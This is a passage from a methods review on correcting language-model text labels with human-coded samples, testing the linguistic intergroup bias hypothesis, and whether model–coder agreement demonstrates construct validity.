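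Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this by giving the model's labels a weight, λ, which ranges from 0, where the method ignores the model, to 1, where it is the plain correction. The best value is estimated from the data, and *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) points out that it is closely related to the correlation between the model's labels and the human ones. With the bad model above, the best weight is about 0.26, and the model then adds as much information as 9% more human labels. In the example with groups A and B, the best weights are 0.83 and 0.66, which reduce the standard error from 3.2 to 2.9 points. The weighting matters for text measures because ordinary prediction-powered inference removes their bias without guaranteeing any gain in precision, as *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures*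 (2025) notes.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, proposed a related method, design-based supervised learning, which gives every text a corrected score. If no coder has read the text, the score is the model's label. If a coder has, the score is the model's label plus a correction, which is the coder's label minus the model's, divided by the probability that the text would be picked for coding. When that probability is 1 in 50, the difference counts 50 times, for the text and for the 49 like it that nobody read. A post that the model flagged (1) and the coder did not (0) would get a score of 1 − 50 = −49. That score makes no sense for a single post, but the average over all posts is right, and the researcher can use the scores as the outcome in a regression.

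When researchers estimate an average from a simple random sample, design-based supervised learning gives the same result as plain prediction-powered inference. Its advantage is that researchers can code some kinds of text more heavily than others. If outrage is rare, coders could read one in ten of the posts that the model flags and one in a hundred of the rest, and dividing by the probability of selection would correct the imbalance. Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets of labelled text. It gave valid confidence intervals, and its overall errors were about as small as those of methods that aim only at good prediction and don't guarantee valid intervals.

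Ludwig and colleagues directly tested how well a small human sample can correct estimates based on model labels. They used descriptions of bills introduced in the US Congress, which trained annotators had already sorted into policy areas such as health or defence. They drew 5,000 bills at random, had a model label the policy area, and regressed the label on facts about the bill, such as whether its sponsor was a Democrat. They then used the annotators' labels for 250 of the bills to correct the slope. They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of topic, predictor, prompt and model, with four OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 mini and nano.

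In most combinations the uncorrected slopes were substantially biased, and in many their confidence intervals missed the true value far too often. The corrected slopes were close to unbiased in every combination, and their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. They were also always more precise on average than slopes from the 250 human labels alone. Samples of 125 gave similar results. The test favours the method a little, because the researchers picked the human sample at random and treated the annotators' labels as correct. A real study has to make sure that its sample is random and its human labels are accurate.

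### What the human sample has to be

The correction is valid only if researchers choose the texts or people for the human sample at random, giving each a known, nonzero chance of selection. If coders in the invented example skipped posts with slang because those were hard to judge, they might see only posts that the model wrongly flags 5% of the time in both groups. The correction would then be the same for both groups, and the false 7-point gap would remain in a result that appeared to be properly corrected.

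The human sample must also come from the population that the model's output is meant to represent. That is easy to arrange for posts but harder for participants, because psychologists often recruit students or online volunteers and want to draw conclusions about a country. A correction estimated on students removes the model's error about students, but not necessarily its error about the rest of the country. Hullman and colleagues describe a method by Guerdan and others that combines the correction with reweighting of the human sample. It stays valid if the researcher has correctly modelled either how the sample differs from the population or how people's answers depend on their characteristics, though the researcher cannot be certain that either model is correct.

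The model also must not have learned from the human sample. If researchers fine-tune a model on the 400 coded posts and then use the same posts to estimate its error, the error will look too small. Rewording the prompt until it fits those posts causes the same problem more slowly. Ludwig and colleagues suggest using the human sample both to choose the model and prompt with the least bias and to make the correction. That is probably harmless with a handful of prompts, but with hundreds it would be safer to set aside separate posts for each purpose. The requirement that the model not learn from the human sample is narrower than Ludwig and colleagues' "no training leakage" condition for predicting outcomes from text, which covers all of the model's training data.

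Finally, the correction can only bring the estimate to what human labels would have given. Brady and colleagues found that readers overestimated how outraged the writers of tweets had felt, so an estimate corrected with readers' labels would inherit the overestimate. To measure the writers' feelings, the human data would have to be the writers' own reports.

Ludwig and colleagues ask researchers to consider first whether there is any measurement procedure, however expensive, whose result they would trust. If there is, a small sample of those measurements is worth paying for. If there isn't, a researcher could define the construct as whatever GPT-4o returns for a given prompt. No correction would then be necessary, but the construct would change with each new model, and findings about it would tell us little about people. To work out what the concept means, Ludwig and colleagues recommend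 studying where the model and experts disagree.

### When the correction gains little

Correcting model labels with human labels removes bias whatever the model's quality, but it saves much human effort only if the model predicts well. With the best weight on the model's labels and a very large number of them, n human labels give as precise an average as n / (1 − r²) human labels would on their own, where r is the correlation between the model's labels and the human ones. A correlation of 0.9 is equivalent to having more than five times as many human labels, 0.7 to about twice as many, and 0.35 to only about 14% more.

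The gains from adding simulated participants to human data have been small. Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones and got at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions, so it took about 78 simulated decisions to replace one human decision. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) applied prediction-powered inference to two large social surveys, using 100 human responses as the standard, and increased the effective sample size by up to 14%. By the formula for averages, a correlation of roughly 0.35 between simulated and human responses would produce both results.

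Better models may raise that figure, but Hullman and colleagues doubt that it can go very high. People give different answers to the same question on different days, and many people's views on one issue do little to predict their views on another, so some of the variation has no pattern for a model to learn. Coding text is more promising, because trained coders agree with one another much more than participants do. In the invented example, the model's labels correlate 0.85 with the coders' in group A and 0.71 in group B. With the best weights, 200 coded posts per group combined with the model's labels give about as much precision as 500 coded posts per group alone.

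A human sample large enough to estimate the model's error reliably may already be large enough to test the hypothesis, so some researchers may reasonably ask why they should add model output. Hullman and colleagues raise this question themselves, and expect the method to be useful mainly where precision matters a great deal and human data are expensive, as with health interventions.

Ashwin and colleagues go further and argue that researchers who already have human labels do better to train a small classifier on them than to use a language model. Their classifiers had an average F1 of 0.54, against GPT-3.5's 0.41, and their errors were related to the speakers' characteristics for only one of the 19 codes. Regression results from the classifiers' labels were close to those from the sociologists' labels and had smaller standard errors.

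The recommendation was sound for those interviews and those models. It is not a reason to avoid the correction, which works with any source of predictions, including a small classifier. Subtracting whatever relation exists between errors and characteristics gives better protection than looking for one and finding none. A researcher could train the classifier on part of the coded sample, use the rest to correct it, and choose between the classifier and the language model by which correlates better with the coders.

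Even a good correction makes small effects harder to find. In the invented example, the model's 10,000 labels per group gave a standard error of 0.7 points, but the corrected standard error is 3.2 points, so a study would usually miss a real gap of 2 points. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tried corrections across 37 labelling tasks and also found that they reduced false findings but increased missed ones. The main remedy is to collect more human labels. The correction's guarantee also holds only in the long run, so an unlucky human sample can still shift a single study's estimate in the wrong direction.

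Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) try to get more out of the same human data in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*. They study randomised experiments in which researchers observe the real outcome for some participants and have model predictions for all of them. The usual confidence intervals rely on large samples. They derive estimates of the average treatment effect that are also unbiased in small samples, provided the design is transparent, and work out when each version improves precision. Their software package, *mixedsubjects* (2026), has seven estimators, including the plain difference between human groups. It also calculates how to divide a budget between recruiting people and generating predictions. The money is better spent on people when the predictions carry little information.

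## Testing the linguistic intergroup bias hypothesis with language models

A human-coded sample can correct a model's errors, but only if the coders score the quantity the theory is about. Research on the linguistic intergroup bias shows how that condition can fail. Maass, Salvi and colleagues (1989), in *Language use in intergroup contexts*, proposed that people use more abstract words for good behaviour by their own group and for bad behaviour by other groups. For example, people might say that a rival who hits someone "is aggressive", but that a teammate who does so "hit Jim". Abstract words make an act look like part of a person's character, so this habit would help stereotypes persist.

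| | Ingroup member | Outgroup member |
|---|---|---|
| Desirable behaviour | Abstract | Concrete |
| Undesirable behaviour | Concrete | Abstract |

The hypothesis predicts an interaction in which the desirability of a behavior has opposite effects on how abstractly people describe the ingroup and the outgroup. People need not describe either group more abstractly overall.

### What counts as abstract

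The hypothesis takes its scale of abstractness from *The Cognitive Functions of Linguistic Categories in Describing Persons* (Semin and Fiedler, 1988), which sorts the words people use about one another into four categories, ordered from most concrete to most abstract.

| Category | Criterion | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive action verb | Every instance shares a physical feature, as kicking always involves a foot | kick, phone, kiss |
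| Interpretive action verb | The act has a beginning and an end, but its instances need not look alike | help, cheat, imitate |
| State verb | A mental or emotional state with no clear beginning or end | like, hate, envy |
| Adjective | A property of a person | brutal, extraverted |

Sentences become more abstract further down the table, meaning that they convey more about the person and less about the situation, imply a more lasting quality, and are harder to check. "She is brutal" is therefore abstract, even though it is not vague. Semin and Fiedler's first two studies found that these properties vary systematically across the categories.

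### The original evidence

*The Linguistic Intergroup Bias* (Harris, 1998) describes the first experiment by Maass and colleagues. The participants belonged to rival horse-racing teams from northern Italy. They saw drawings of someone in their own team's colours or a rival's doing something good or something bad, such as drugging a horse. For each drawing they chose one of four sentences, one from each of Semin and Fiedler's categories, and their choices followed the predicted pattern. Because the drawings fixed what each person did, the researchers did not have to guess whether the two groups had behaved differently.

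In the second experiment, participants wrote their own descriptions. The abstract of the 1989 paper reports the same results as in the first, but according to Harris the pattern held only for the outgroup, and people described their own team's behaviour abstractly whether it was good or bad. This qualification matters for research on tweets and online comments, which people also write in their own words.

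Harris reports other partial results. When Italian newspapers covered the national football team, the predicted pattern appeared in comments on the opponents but not on the Italian side. Residents of two rival towns showed the bias when they described specific acts, but not when they summed up a town in general. One of Harris's own experiments, with 143 students, supported none of the hypotheses, and another, with 256, found biased wording only when the behaviour was typical of the group.

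The result for typical behaviour fits a rival explanation. People may choose abstract words for whatever they expect, and they usually expect good things of their own group. Maass, Milesi and colleagues (1995), in *Linguistic intergroup bias*, separated the two explanations by asking 151 northern and southern Italians to describe people from both regions. Both groups agreed that southerners were hospitable and northerners materialistic. A northerner protecting the ingroup should describe a southerner's hospitality concretely, but one following expectations should describe it abstractly. Participants described expected behaviour more abstractly, whether it was good or bad.

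In *On the different uses of linguistic abstractness*, Fiedler, Bluemke and colleagues (2003) suggest that "linguistic intergroup bias" may be a misnomer. In their study, seventy-five students wrote about East Germans to a fictitious Swede. The students used more abstract words for typical traits, but also for traits that contradicted what the Swede already believed. Explaining something surprising seems to call for abstract words too.

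Group loyalty still plays some part. Maass, Ceccarelli and Rudin (1996) ran experiments with hunters and environmentalists and with northern and southern Italians. In this second paper, *Linguistic intergroup bias*, they found a larger bias among people whose group they had threatened. So a study of text can at most test for the pattern of wording, and finding out why people write that way takes experiments like these.

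### Tweets between members of Congress

Govindarajan, Atwell and colleagues (2023), in *How people talk about each other*, built a dataset of tweets in which one member of the US Congress mentions another. A tweet counts as ingroup if both belong to the same party, so no coder has to decide who belongs to which group. Neural models were much better than people at identifying from the text whether a tweet was ingroup or outgroup, so politicians evidently write differently about members of their own party than about members of the other.

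Govindarajan, Mahowald and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Probing for the Influence of Affect and Specificity on Intergroup Bias*, then asked whether the difference resembles the one Maass and colleagues described. They replaced the original measure of abstractness, which they said covers only the predicate, and judgments of social desirability, which they considered too ad hoc for large-scale work.

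The study replaced abstractness with specificity, the amount of detail in the whole tweet, which an existing program scored from 1 to 5. It replaced desirability with affect, the writer's feeling towards the colleague. Three annotators read each of 3,033 tweets, with the colleague's name changed to "Doe", and judged whether the writer felt warmly or coldly about Doe and approved or disapproved of Doe's behaviour. Their agreement was moderate (kappa was 0.53 for the first question and 0.56 for the second). A tweet counted as positive if the writer was warm or approving and as negative otherwise, so a neutral tweet about a joint hearing would count as negative.

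The revised hypothesis was that politicians write with less detail when they are positive about their own side or negative about the other. Affect correlated 0.2 with group, so writers were somewhat warmer towards their own party, which is unsurprising and not what the original hypothesis is about. Specificity correlated −0.07 with group, so tweets about party colleagues were slightly less detailed. The researchers describe this as no correlation, although it was statistically significant. The correlation was −0.13 when they left out tweets with middling specificity.

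Neither correlation tests the interaction. Suppose the revised hypothesis were exactly right, with an average specificity of 3 where it predicts general language and 4 where it predicts detail. If half the tweets about each group were positive, both groups would average 3.5 and the correlation would be zero. If three quarters were positive, ingroup tweets would average 3.25 and outgroup tweets 3.75. In the data, 75.2% of all tweets were positive, so the hypothesis predicts a negative correlation. But a negative correlation would also appear if politicians simply sent their colleagues generic congratulations.

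The researchers looked for the interaction inside a language model. They did not report a comparison of the average specificity of the four kinds of tweet, which would also have tested it. They fine-tuned BERTweet, a model trained on 850 million tweets, to predict whether a tweet was about a party colleague. They then trained simple classifiers to find the directions in the model's word embeddings that separate positive from negative affect, shifted the embeddings along those directions, and checked how the predictions changed. They did the same for specificity. If the model had learned the hypothesised pattern, shifting the embeddings towards positive affect would make it classify general tweets as ingroup and detailed ones as outgroup.

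A strong push towards positive affect made the model classify almost every test tweet as ingroup, however detailed the tweet was, and a push towards negative affect did the opposite. A push towards more specificity had no more effect than random changes did. A push towards less specificity eventually made the model classify everything as ingroup, regardless of affect. The researchers call the specificity results inconclusive, partly because the procedure damages the model. Fine-tuning alone had already damaged it. The original model filled the gap in a tweet beginning "Happy" with "birthday", but the fine-tuned one suggested nonsense.

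The experiment would not have settled the question even with an undamaged model, because it shows which cues a model uses to guess a politician's party. If warmth is a good enough cue, the model can guess the party without using specificity, even when writers vary specificity exactly as the theory predicts.

### What a null result means after a substitution

The interaction may have failed to appear because specificity is a poor measure of abstractness. For example, the invented sentence "Doe is a tireless champion of the 2019 bill on first responders' pensions" is full of detail, so it should get a high specificity score, but it describes Doe's character, which makes it abstract in Semin and Fiedler's sense. Conversely, "Doe called someone" has almost no detail, but its verb is in their most concrete category.

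The substitution can also hide a real effect. Suppose abstractness, coded with the original categories, has a correlation of 0.2 with the pattern the theory predicts. If lack of specificity has a correlation of 0.4 with abstractness and is otherwise unrelated to the pattern, its expected correlation with the pattern is 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08. A researcher who observes 0.08 cannot tell whether the effect is moderate and the substitute poor, or the effect is tiny and the substitute good. To find out, someone would have to code a sample of the tweets with both measures, which Govindarajan and colleagues do not report doing.

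Affect is also an imperfect substitute for desirability. In the horse-racing experiment, drugging a horse was bad whoever did it. In Congress, whether a writer approves of a vote depends largely on the writer's party, and the two parties do different things. Many tweets, such as birthday greetings, describe no behaviour, and the theory makes no prediction about them.

Govindarajan and colleagues acknowledge the change and present their study as one of intergroup bias "more generally". Read that way, it is weak evidence against their generalisation and almost no evidence for or against the original hypothesis. A positive result would have been similarly limited, since it would have shown that politicians write less detailed praise for their own side, which might only mean that such praise is formulaic.

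A closer test is possible with natural text. Dragojevic, Sink and Mastro (2017), in *Evidence of Linguistic Intergroup Bias in U.S. Print News Coverage of Immigration*, analysed newspaper statements about immigration and found, as predicted, more abstract language in positive statements about the ingroup and negative statements about the outgroup.

### Fan comments on American football

In *Do they mean 'us'?*, Govindarajan, Zang and colleagues (2024) used different substitutes for desirability and abstractness. They collected over 6 million comments that fans had posted on Reddit during 569 National Football League games. Each team has its own forum, so the ingroup is the team whose forum the comment appeared in. In place of desirability, they used the team's chance of winning when the comment was posted, which an existing statistical model estimates from facts such as the score and the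 time left. In place of abstractness, they used whether a comment refers to a team by name, by a player, by "we" or "they", or not at all.

The first author marked every reference to the fan's team, the opponent or another team in 1,499 comments. If a sentence was about a team without mentioning it, as when a fan complains about a conservative play call, the first author tagged the whole sentence. Three students tagged 318 of these comments. Their kappa with one another was 0.69, and their accuracy against the first author's tags was 0.65. The task is hard because a reader has to know, for example, that Lambeau is the Green Bay Packers' stadium.

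Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, reached an F1 of 0.71 after fine-tuning on the other 1,181 comments, and GPT-4o reached 0.69 with instructions and examples. Random tagging would have scored 0.31. Scoring gave partial credit for tags a few characters off. The models did a little better than the students, but Llama had learned from the first author's tags, and the researchers do not conclude that it understands the references better.

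The researchers used Llama to tag 100,000 fan comments and sorted them by the chance that the fan's team would win. As that chance rose, fans referred less often to any team, including their own. Among comments that referred to a team, the share mentioning the opponent rose and the share using "we" fell. If the published slopes are per percentage point of win probability, the share mentioning the fan's own team fell by about 3 percentage points between certain defeat and certain victory. The straight-line fits used averages over 5-point bands of win probability. The fit for "we" explains 61% of the variation in those averages, but individual comments would be far less predictable.

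#### Did the model see the score?

If a tagger is given the team's chance of winning, it could use that to decide whom an ambiguous comment is about. Its errors would then vary with the chance of winning, which could produce a trend even if fans wrote the same way throughout.

The researchers trained versions of Llama with and without the win probability. The two performed almost equally well (0.710 and 0.707), and the researchers used the version without it for the 100,000 comments. They report no correlation between this version's accuracy and the win probability. This is only weak reassurance, because the 318 test comments were spread over 20 bands of win probability, with about 16 in each.

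The score could still have influenced the tags indirectly. The annotators saw the live score, and one worked example in their instructions relies on it. In that example, a Bengals fan writes that they "need points", and the comment is taken to be about the Bengals because they are losing. Llama learned from tags made under those instructions, so it may have learned to tag the kind of thing losing fans write as a reference to the ingroup, even when the ingroup isn't named. That could exaggerate the fall in ingroup references as a team's chances improve. It cannot explain the result for "we", since readers don't need the score to know whom a fan means by "we". The first author's tags for the 1,499 comments show similar overall trends, though these were not statistically significant.

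#### A new regularity

The finding is probably real, but it does not test the hypothesis of Maass and colleagues. Govindarajan and colleagues write that fans of winning teams "abstract away" from referring to their team, but the hypothesis uses "abstract" in a different sense. In Semin and Fiedler's scheme, "we are unstoppable" is an abstract description of the ingroup, which is what the hypothesis predicts for a winning team, but the tagger counts it as an explicit reference to the team. A comment that consists only of cheering contains no description to classify under Semin and Fiedler's scheme.

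Win probability is also a poor measure of whether the behaviour described in a comment was good. In one of the paper's examples, the Jets had a 71.5% chance of winning when one of their fans complained that the defence was getting bullied. The theory would treat the defence's play as bad ingroup behaviour, but judged by win probability, it was a good moment for the team.

Several ordinary explanations would fit the trend. The researchers note that comments get shorter and more excited when a team is winning, and shorter comments have less room for references of any kind. Fans of losing teams discuss what "we" need to do. Different fans may also post at different moments, and teams that often win may have fans who write differently. Comparing the same fans at different points in one game would rule out some of these explanations.

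The researchers describe their result as complementing the hypothesis, which is fair if they mean they found another way group membership may shape language. Testing the hypothesis itself would require a different analysis of the same comments. Coders or a model would pick out descriptions of what a team or player did, judge whether each act was good or bad, and classify the verb or adjective used to describe it. According to Harris, trained judges did much the same for the Italian newspapers, on a far smaller scale.

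### Programs that keep the theory's categories

Researchers had automated the original categories before either of these studies. Seih, Beier and Pennebaker (2017), in *Development and examination of the linguistic category model*, computerised Semin and Fiedler's scheme. Collins and Boyd (2025), in *Automating the Detection of Linguistic Intergroup Bias Through Computerized Language Analysis*, explain that the tool combines a dictionary of 7,489 verbs, sorted into the three verb categories, with a program that finds adjectives and nouns. Each word gets a weight, and the text's abstraction score is the average weight:

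(1 × descriptive verbs + 2 × interpretive verbs + 3 × state verbs + 4 × adjectives + 5 × nouns) / all such words

A text with two descriptive verbs and one adjective scores (1 + 1 + 4) / 3 = 2. Collins and Boyd know of no psychometric test of these weights, and researchers dispute whether nouns belong at the top. But the score at least follows the theory's definition of abstractness. Collins and Boyd contrast it with ratings in which a word, such as "justice", is abstract if people cannot experience its meaning through the senses. Those ratings also substitute a different construct with the same name.

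Testing the hypothesis requires measuring whether a description is positive or negative as well as how abstract it is. Collins and Boyd therefore added a program that labels each sentence as positive or negative, and subtracted the abstraction score of a text's negative sentences from that of its positive ones. They compared eight versions of this procedure with hand coding on 76 short texts. The writers had read about a member of a fictional group and then described the person as if to friends. What they read was worded to make either the person's good or bad behaviour sound more typical. Two coders who did not know the study's purpose had agreed closely on both desirability (kappa 0.91) and abstractness (0.86).

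The automated bias scores correlated with the hand-coded ones at between 0.35 and 0.46. Part of that agreement may reflect which behaviours the texts mention rather than how they are worded. Abstraction scores should run from 1 to 5, but some of the reported averages are as low as 0.63, which is possible only if some scores were zero. The zeros most likely came from texts with no sentence of the kind being scored. A text that mentions only good behaviour would then look strongly biased, whatever its wording.

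Hand coding had originally shown a significant interaction between the version people read and the desirability of the behaviour they described. The four procedures that used the sentiment program CoreNLP reproduced this interaction, but the four that used VADER did not. Even the procedure that Collins and Boyd recommend, which uses CoreNLP, reproduced the interaction for a different reason. The table gives the average abstraction scores.

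| Version that people had read | Coding | Good behaviour | Bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | By hand | 3.39 | 2.53 |
| Favourable | Automated | 2.76 | 2.61 |
| Unfavourable | By hand | 2.74 | 2.89 |
| Unfavourable | Automated | 1.89 | 2.96 |

Hand scoring showed a significant bias only among readers of the favourable version, who described good behaviour more abstractly. Automated scoring showed a significant bias only among readers of the unfavourable version, who described bad behaviour more abstractly. Both analyses found a significant interaction, but they give opposite answers about which kind of biased text passes its bias on to readers. The program used the theory's own categories, and the disagreement probably came mainly from deciding which sentences were good or bad. Collins and Boyd found that this step made the largest difference between their procedures.

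The texts also suit the expectation account better than the ingroup one. The group was fictional and nobody compared it with their own, so readers could follow their expectations but had no ingroup to protect. Collins and Boyd acknowledge this and suggest calling what their method detects simply "linguistic bias".

They chose sentiment programs, which are simpler than today's language models, partly because a researcher can see how most of the procedure works. They also argue that training a complex model would take more hand-coded text than this field can easily produce. That second argument is weaker for prompted models, which can work from a few examples. Semin and Fiedler's criteria would fit in a prompt, which could ask whether every instance of an act shares a physical feature, and whether the sentence describes an act, a state or a lasting quality.

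Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid (2025), in *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models*, had five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B, label the features of a sentence that signal a stereotype. One feature was whether the sentence describes behaviour in a particular situation or an enduring characteristic, which is roughly the contrast between the two ends of Semin and Fiedler's scale. The models were generally good at finding and classifying the words that name a group, but sometimes struggled to classify the behaviour that the sentence attributes to it, and a test of the hypothesis depends on that judgement. More worked examples in the prompt improved the results significantly, and the two larger models did better than the three smaller ones, so current models may well do better.

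## Whether agreement with human coders shows validity

Collins and Boyd judged their programs by how closely the scores matched hand coding. Most studies that label text with a language model do the same and go on to the analysis if the F1 or kappa is high enough.

Critics accept the agreement figures but say they establish only reliability. A coder and a model that read the same post under the same instructions are using similar methods, and Campbell and Fiske counted agreement between similar methods as reliability. Defenders can reply that trained people applying the theory's definition are the best available judges of what a text expresses, so if a model's labels match theirs, its labels are as valid as theirs. Which side is right depends on how the model and the people arrive at the same label.

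### Right labels from surface cues

Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, argues that a model can give the label a trained coder would give without checking any of the conditions the theory sets. It may rely on a surface cue, a feature of the wording that usually accompanies the construct. The main example is care, one of the basic concerns to which moral foundations theory traces moral judgments. A text expresses care if it presents a being that suffers, treats the suffering as morally important and takes a stance on it. Words such as "hurt" and "victim" are common in such texts, so a model could agree well with coders by responding to the words alone.

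A model can agree closely with human coders even if it relies on a surface cue. Suppose that coders label a post as care only if it condemns someone's suffering. Of 1,000 posts, 200 do so and another 20 merely report suffering, as a traffic bulletin does. A model that labels every mention of suffering as care finds all 200 true cases and adds 20 false ones, which gives an F1 of 0.95. On 1,000 news items, of which 100 condemn suffering and 300 merely report it, the same model's F1 falls to 0.40, because most mentions of suffering are now reports.

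Such a shortcut may even be welcome if the aim is prediction. Pita cites a study in which GPT-4 identified Twitter users' political affiliation from their tweets with 93% accuracy, better than experts, partly by treating Bible quotations as a sign of conservatism. But a researcher who used those labels to test whether conservatives quote the Bible more often would be certain to find that they do.

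Two experiments on simpler tasks show that models take shortcuts. McCoy and others trained several models, including BERT, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the models learned to answer yes when the two shared most of their words. The researchers then wrote pairs for which that shortcut gives the wrong answer, like "The judge was praised by the lawyer" and "The judge praised the lawyer". The models were right less than 10% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Min and others replaced the labels of the worked examples in a prompt with random ones, and performance fell by at most 5%. The examples had apparently activated associations the models already had, without teaching them the coding scheme. Pita acknowledges that neither experiment involved a theoretical construct, and the models in both are old.

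### Three hidden steps

Pita calls an instrument "theory-naive" if it gets from text to label without using the relations in the construct's nomological network. He names three points at which a researcher can lose track of how the instrument assigns its labels.

If the prompt gives only the construct's name, the model fills in whatever it associates with "care" (definitional opacity). If the prompt lists the components, the model may still return a label without indicating which words in the text satisfied which component (inferential opacity). If the model reports evidence for each component, the researcher may still not know how it combined them, for instance whether a missing moral stance rules care out or whether enough suffering makes up for it (compositional opacity). Researchers have to address these problems in this order, because they cannot ask for evidence about unlisted components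 or combine unrecorded judgments.

Most careful prompts deal only with the first. Rathje and colleagues defined each moral foundation in the question, but the model answered with only a 1 or 0.

This argument shows that high agreement cannot rule out a shortcut, but not that any particular model takes one. Pita makes the stronger claim that models probably do take shortcuts when they code theoretical constructs, based largely on what happens to their labels when researchers change the prompt.

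### Moral foundations and the wording of the prompt

Moral foundations theory usually lists five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority (respect for hierarchy and tradition) and sanctity (also called purity). Some versions split fairness into equality and proportionality. Several teams have tested models on the same collection of Reddit comments, which trained coders had labeled with the foundations each comment expressed.

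Rathje and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo 16,123 comments and asked a separate yes-or-no question about each moral foundation. The models matched the human coders 90 to 98% of the time on every foundation, mainly because most comments express none of them. GPT-4's F1 was 0.53 for care, 0.19 for purity and 0.17 for proportionality. Pita reports that, in the same study, GPT-4 found about 15% of the comments that the coders had marked for authority. GPT-4 Turbo found only about 5%.

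*Large Language Models meet moral values* (Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues, 2025) used the same collection but asked the model which of all the foundations applied. According to Pita, GPT-4's precision for authority with that prompt was 0.13 to 0.19, so more than four in five of its authority labels were wrong. He concludes that the model under-coded authority with one prompt and over-coded it with the other.

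The figures support this less firmly than it seems. How often a model applies a label, relative to the coders, is its recall divided by its precision, so both numbers are needed. Pita gives the best model's F1 for authority in the second study as 0.25. If its precision was 0.19, its recall was about 0.37 and it marked roughly twice as many comments as the coders did, so over-coding is plausible. But the studies differed in more than the prompt. Bulla and colleagues tested the choice of foundation on the assumption that the comment was moral. Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, also criticise them for removing ambiguous comments and for handling disagreement between coders in an unusual way.

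Abdurahman and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison because they changed the prompt but kept the posts the same. According to Pita's account of their figures, GPT-3.5 applied the authority label 96% more often than the human coders when the prompt contained only instructions, and 38% less often when it included worked examples. Average F1 across all the foundations rose from 0.22 to 0.32. A researcher who checked only F1 would have seen a modest improvement and missed that the model had gone from overcounting authority to undercounting it.

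Care gave more consistent results in these studies. Models coded it better than any other foundation, and Pita reports that the prompt changes that reversed the error on authority left the results for care stable. Care is also easier for people to code. When Bulla and colleagues scored the coders the same way as the models, the best coder's F1 against the others was 0.87 for care and 0.67 for authority. The model's 0.25 on authority is so far below 0.67 that the difficulty of the task cannot fully explain the gap.

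#### Newer models

Skórski and Landowska tested more recent models, the newest of which were Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, both from spring 2025. They compared five prompted models with a fine-tuned BERT-type classifier. The table gives F1 scores on the Reddit comments with a simple prompt.

| Foundation | Five prompted models | Classifier trained on Reddit comments | Classifier trained on tweets |
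|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.51–0.62 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Fairness | 0.31–0.56 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Authority | 0.29–0.46 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Loyalty | 0.14–0.40 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Sanctity | 0.12–0.33 | 0.44 | 0.39 |

The best prompted models did about as well on most foundations as a classifier trained on a different platform, but clearly worse than one trained on the same platform. The newest model was not always the best; Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.42 on authority, while its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.46.

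A revised prompt raised Sonnet 3.7's recall on authority from 0.48 to 0.76 and cut its precision from 0.44 to 0.32. F1 barely changed (0.46 and 0.45), but the published error rates imply that the share of comments the model marked as authority rose from about 21% to about 45%, compared with the coders' 19%. The share it marked as care also rose, from 28% to 42%, compared with the coders' 27%. Care is therefore less sensitive to the prompt than authority but still not stable, which weakens the contrast Pita draws.

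No one seems to have published a comparable test of 2026 models. Current models probably score higher, but it is unclear whether they are also less sensitive to prompt wording, and a higher F1 would not answer that question.

### When people and model make the same mistake

Changing the prompt exposes errors on which the model and the human coders differ. Errors they share are harder to find because they count as successes when the model's codes are compared with the coders'. To detect shared errors, a researcher needs evidence that comes from neither the model nor the coders.

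*Can Large Language Models Detect Verbal Indicators of Romantic Attraction?* (Matz, Peters and colleagues, 2024) compared predictions by GPT-4 and by people with the outcomes of real speed dates. In 2007, 187 American students went on four-minute dates and afterwards indicated whom they wanted to see again. In 23% of the 964 dates studied, both said yes and exchanged contact details. The researchers gave GPT-4 the transcripts and asked how likely each couple was to exchange details. Four people judged 500 of the same transcripts, and another group judged videos of the dates. The table shows how strongly each set of predictions correlated with what happened and with how the daters themselves had rated the date.

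| Judge | Exchange of contact details | Daters' own ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, from transcripts | 0.12 | 0.13–0.23 |
| People, from transcripts | 0.13 | 0.33 on average |
| People, from videos | 0.31 | 0.46 on average |

GPT-4's ratings correlated more strongly with those of the human judges (0.21 to 0.35) than with the outcome. Matz and colleagues traced part of this agreement to shared cues, which they measured with LIWC's word lists. A positive tone correlated with higher predictions from both GPT-4 (0.28) and the human judges (0.19), but was almost unrelated to whether the couple exchanged contact details (0.05). Both also overlooked talk about money, which was one of the better signs that a couple would not exchange details.

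Pita describes the shared mistake differently, as a habit of taking words such as "no" and "never" for rejection, when they were slightly more common in successful dates. That was mostly GPT-4's mistake, since negations correlated with the model's predicted outcomes at −0.29 and with people's at only −0.06. Positive tone is a better example of a misconception that people and the model shared.

The study supports the critics less strongly than the comparison of correlations suggests. Whether two people exchange details depends on looks, voice and many other things that a transcript leaves out, and the people who watched the videos did much better. Judges who read the same transcript will tend to agree with one another more than with an outcome that the transcript only partly reveals. The agreement was also modest, so the study is not an example of a model passing the usual test and still being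 invalid. It does show that people's folk theories can influence both the model's ratings and the human ratings they are compared with.

The same problem affects attempts to excuse a model's errors as unavoidable. Pita discusses a method by Xu and others that estimates a task's unavoidable error from the errors that people and a model share. He objects that they may share errors because the texts are hard or because both use the same shortcut, and the overlap looks the same in either case.

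### Public submissions and survey answers

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, compared a model's scores of written submissions with respondents' own survey answers. The submissions came from 857 companies, public bodies, citizens and others who responded to a European Commission consultation on regulating AI. Of these, 348 had also answered survey questions about their concern for safety, their concern for rights and the importance of explainability (being able to explain an AI system's decisions). The researchers had Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, score every submission five times on the same three subjects, from 0 to 5.

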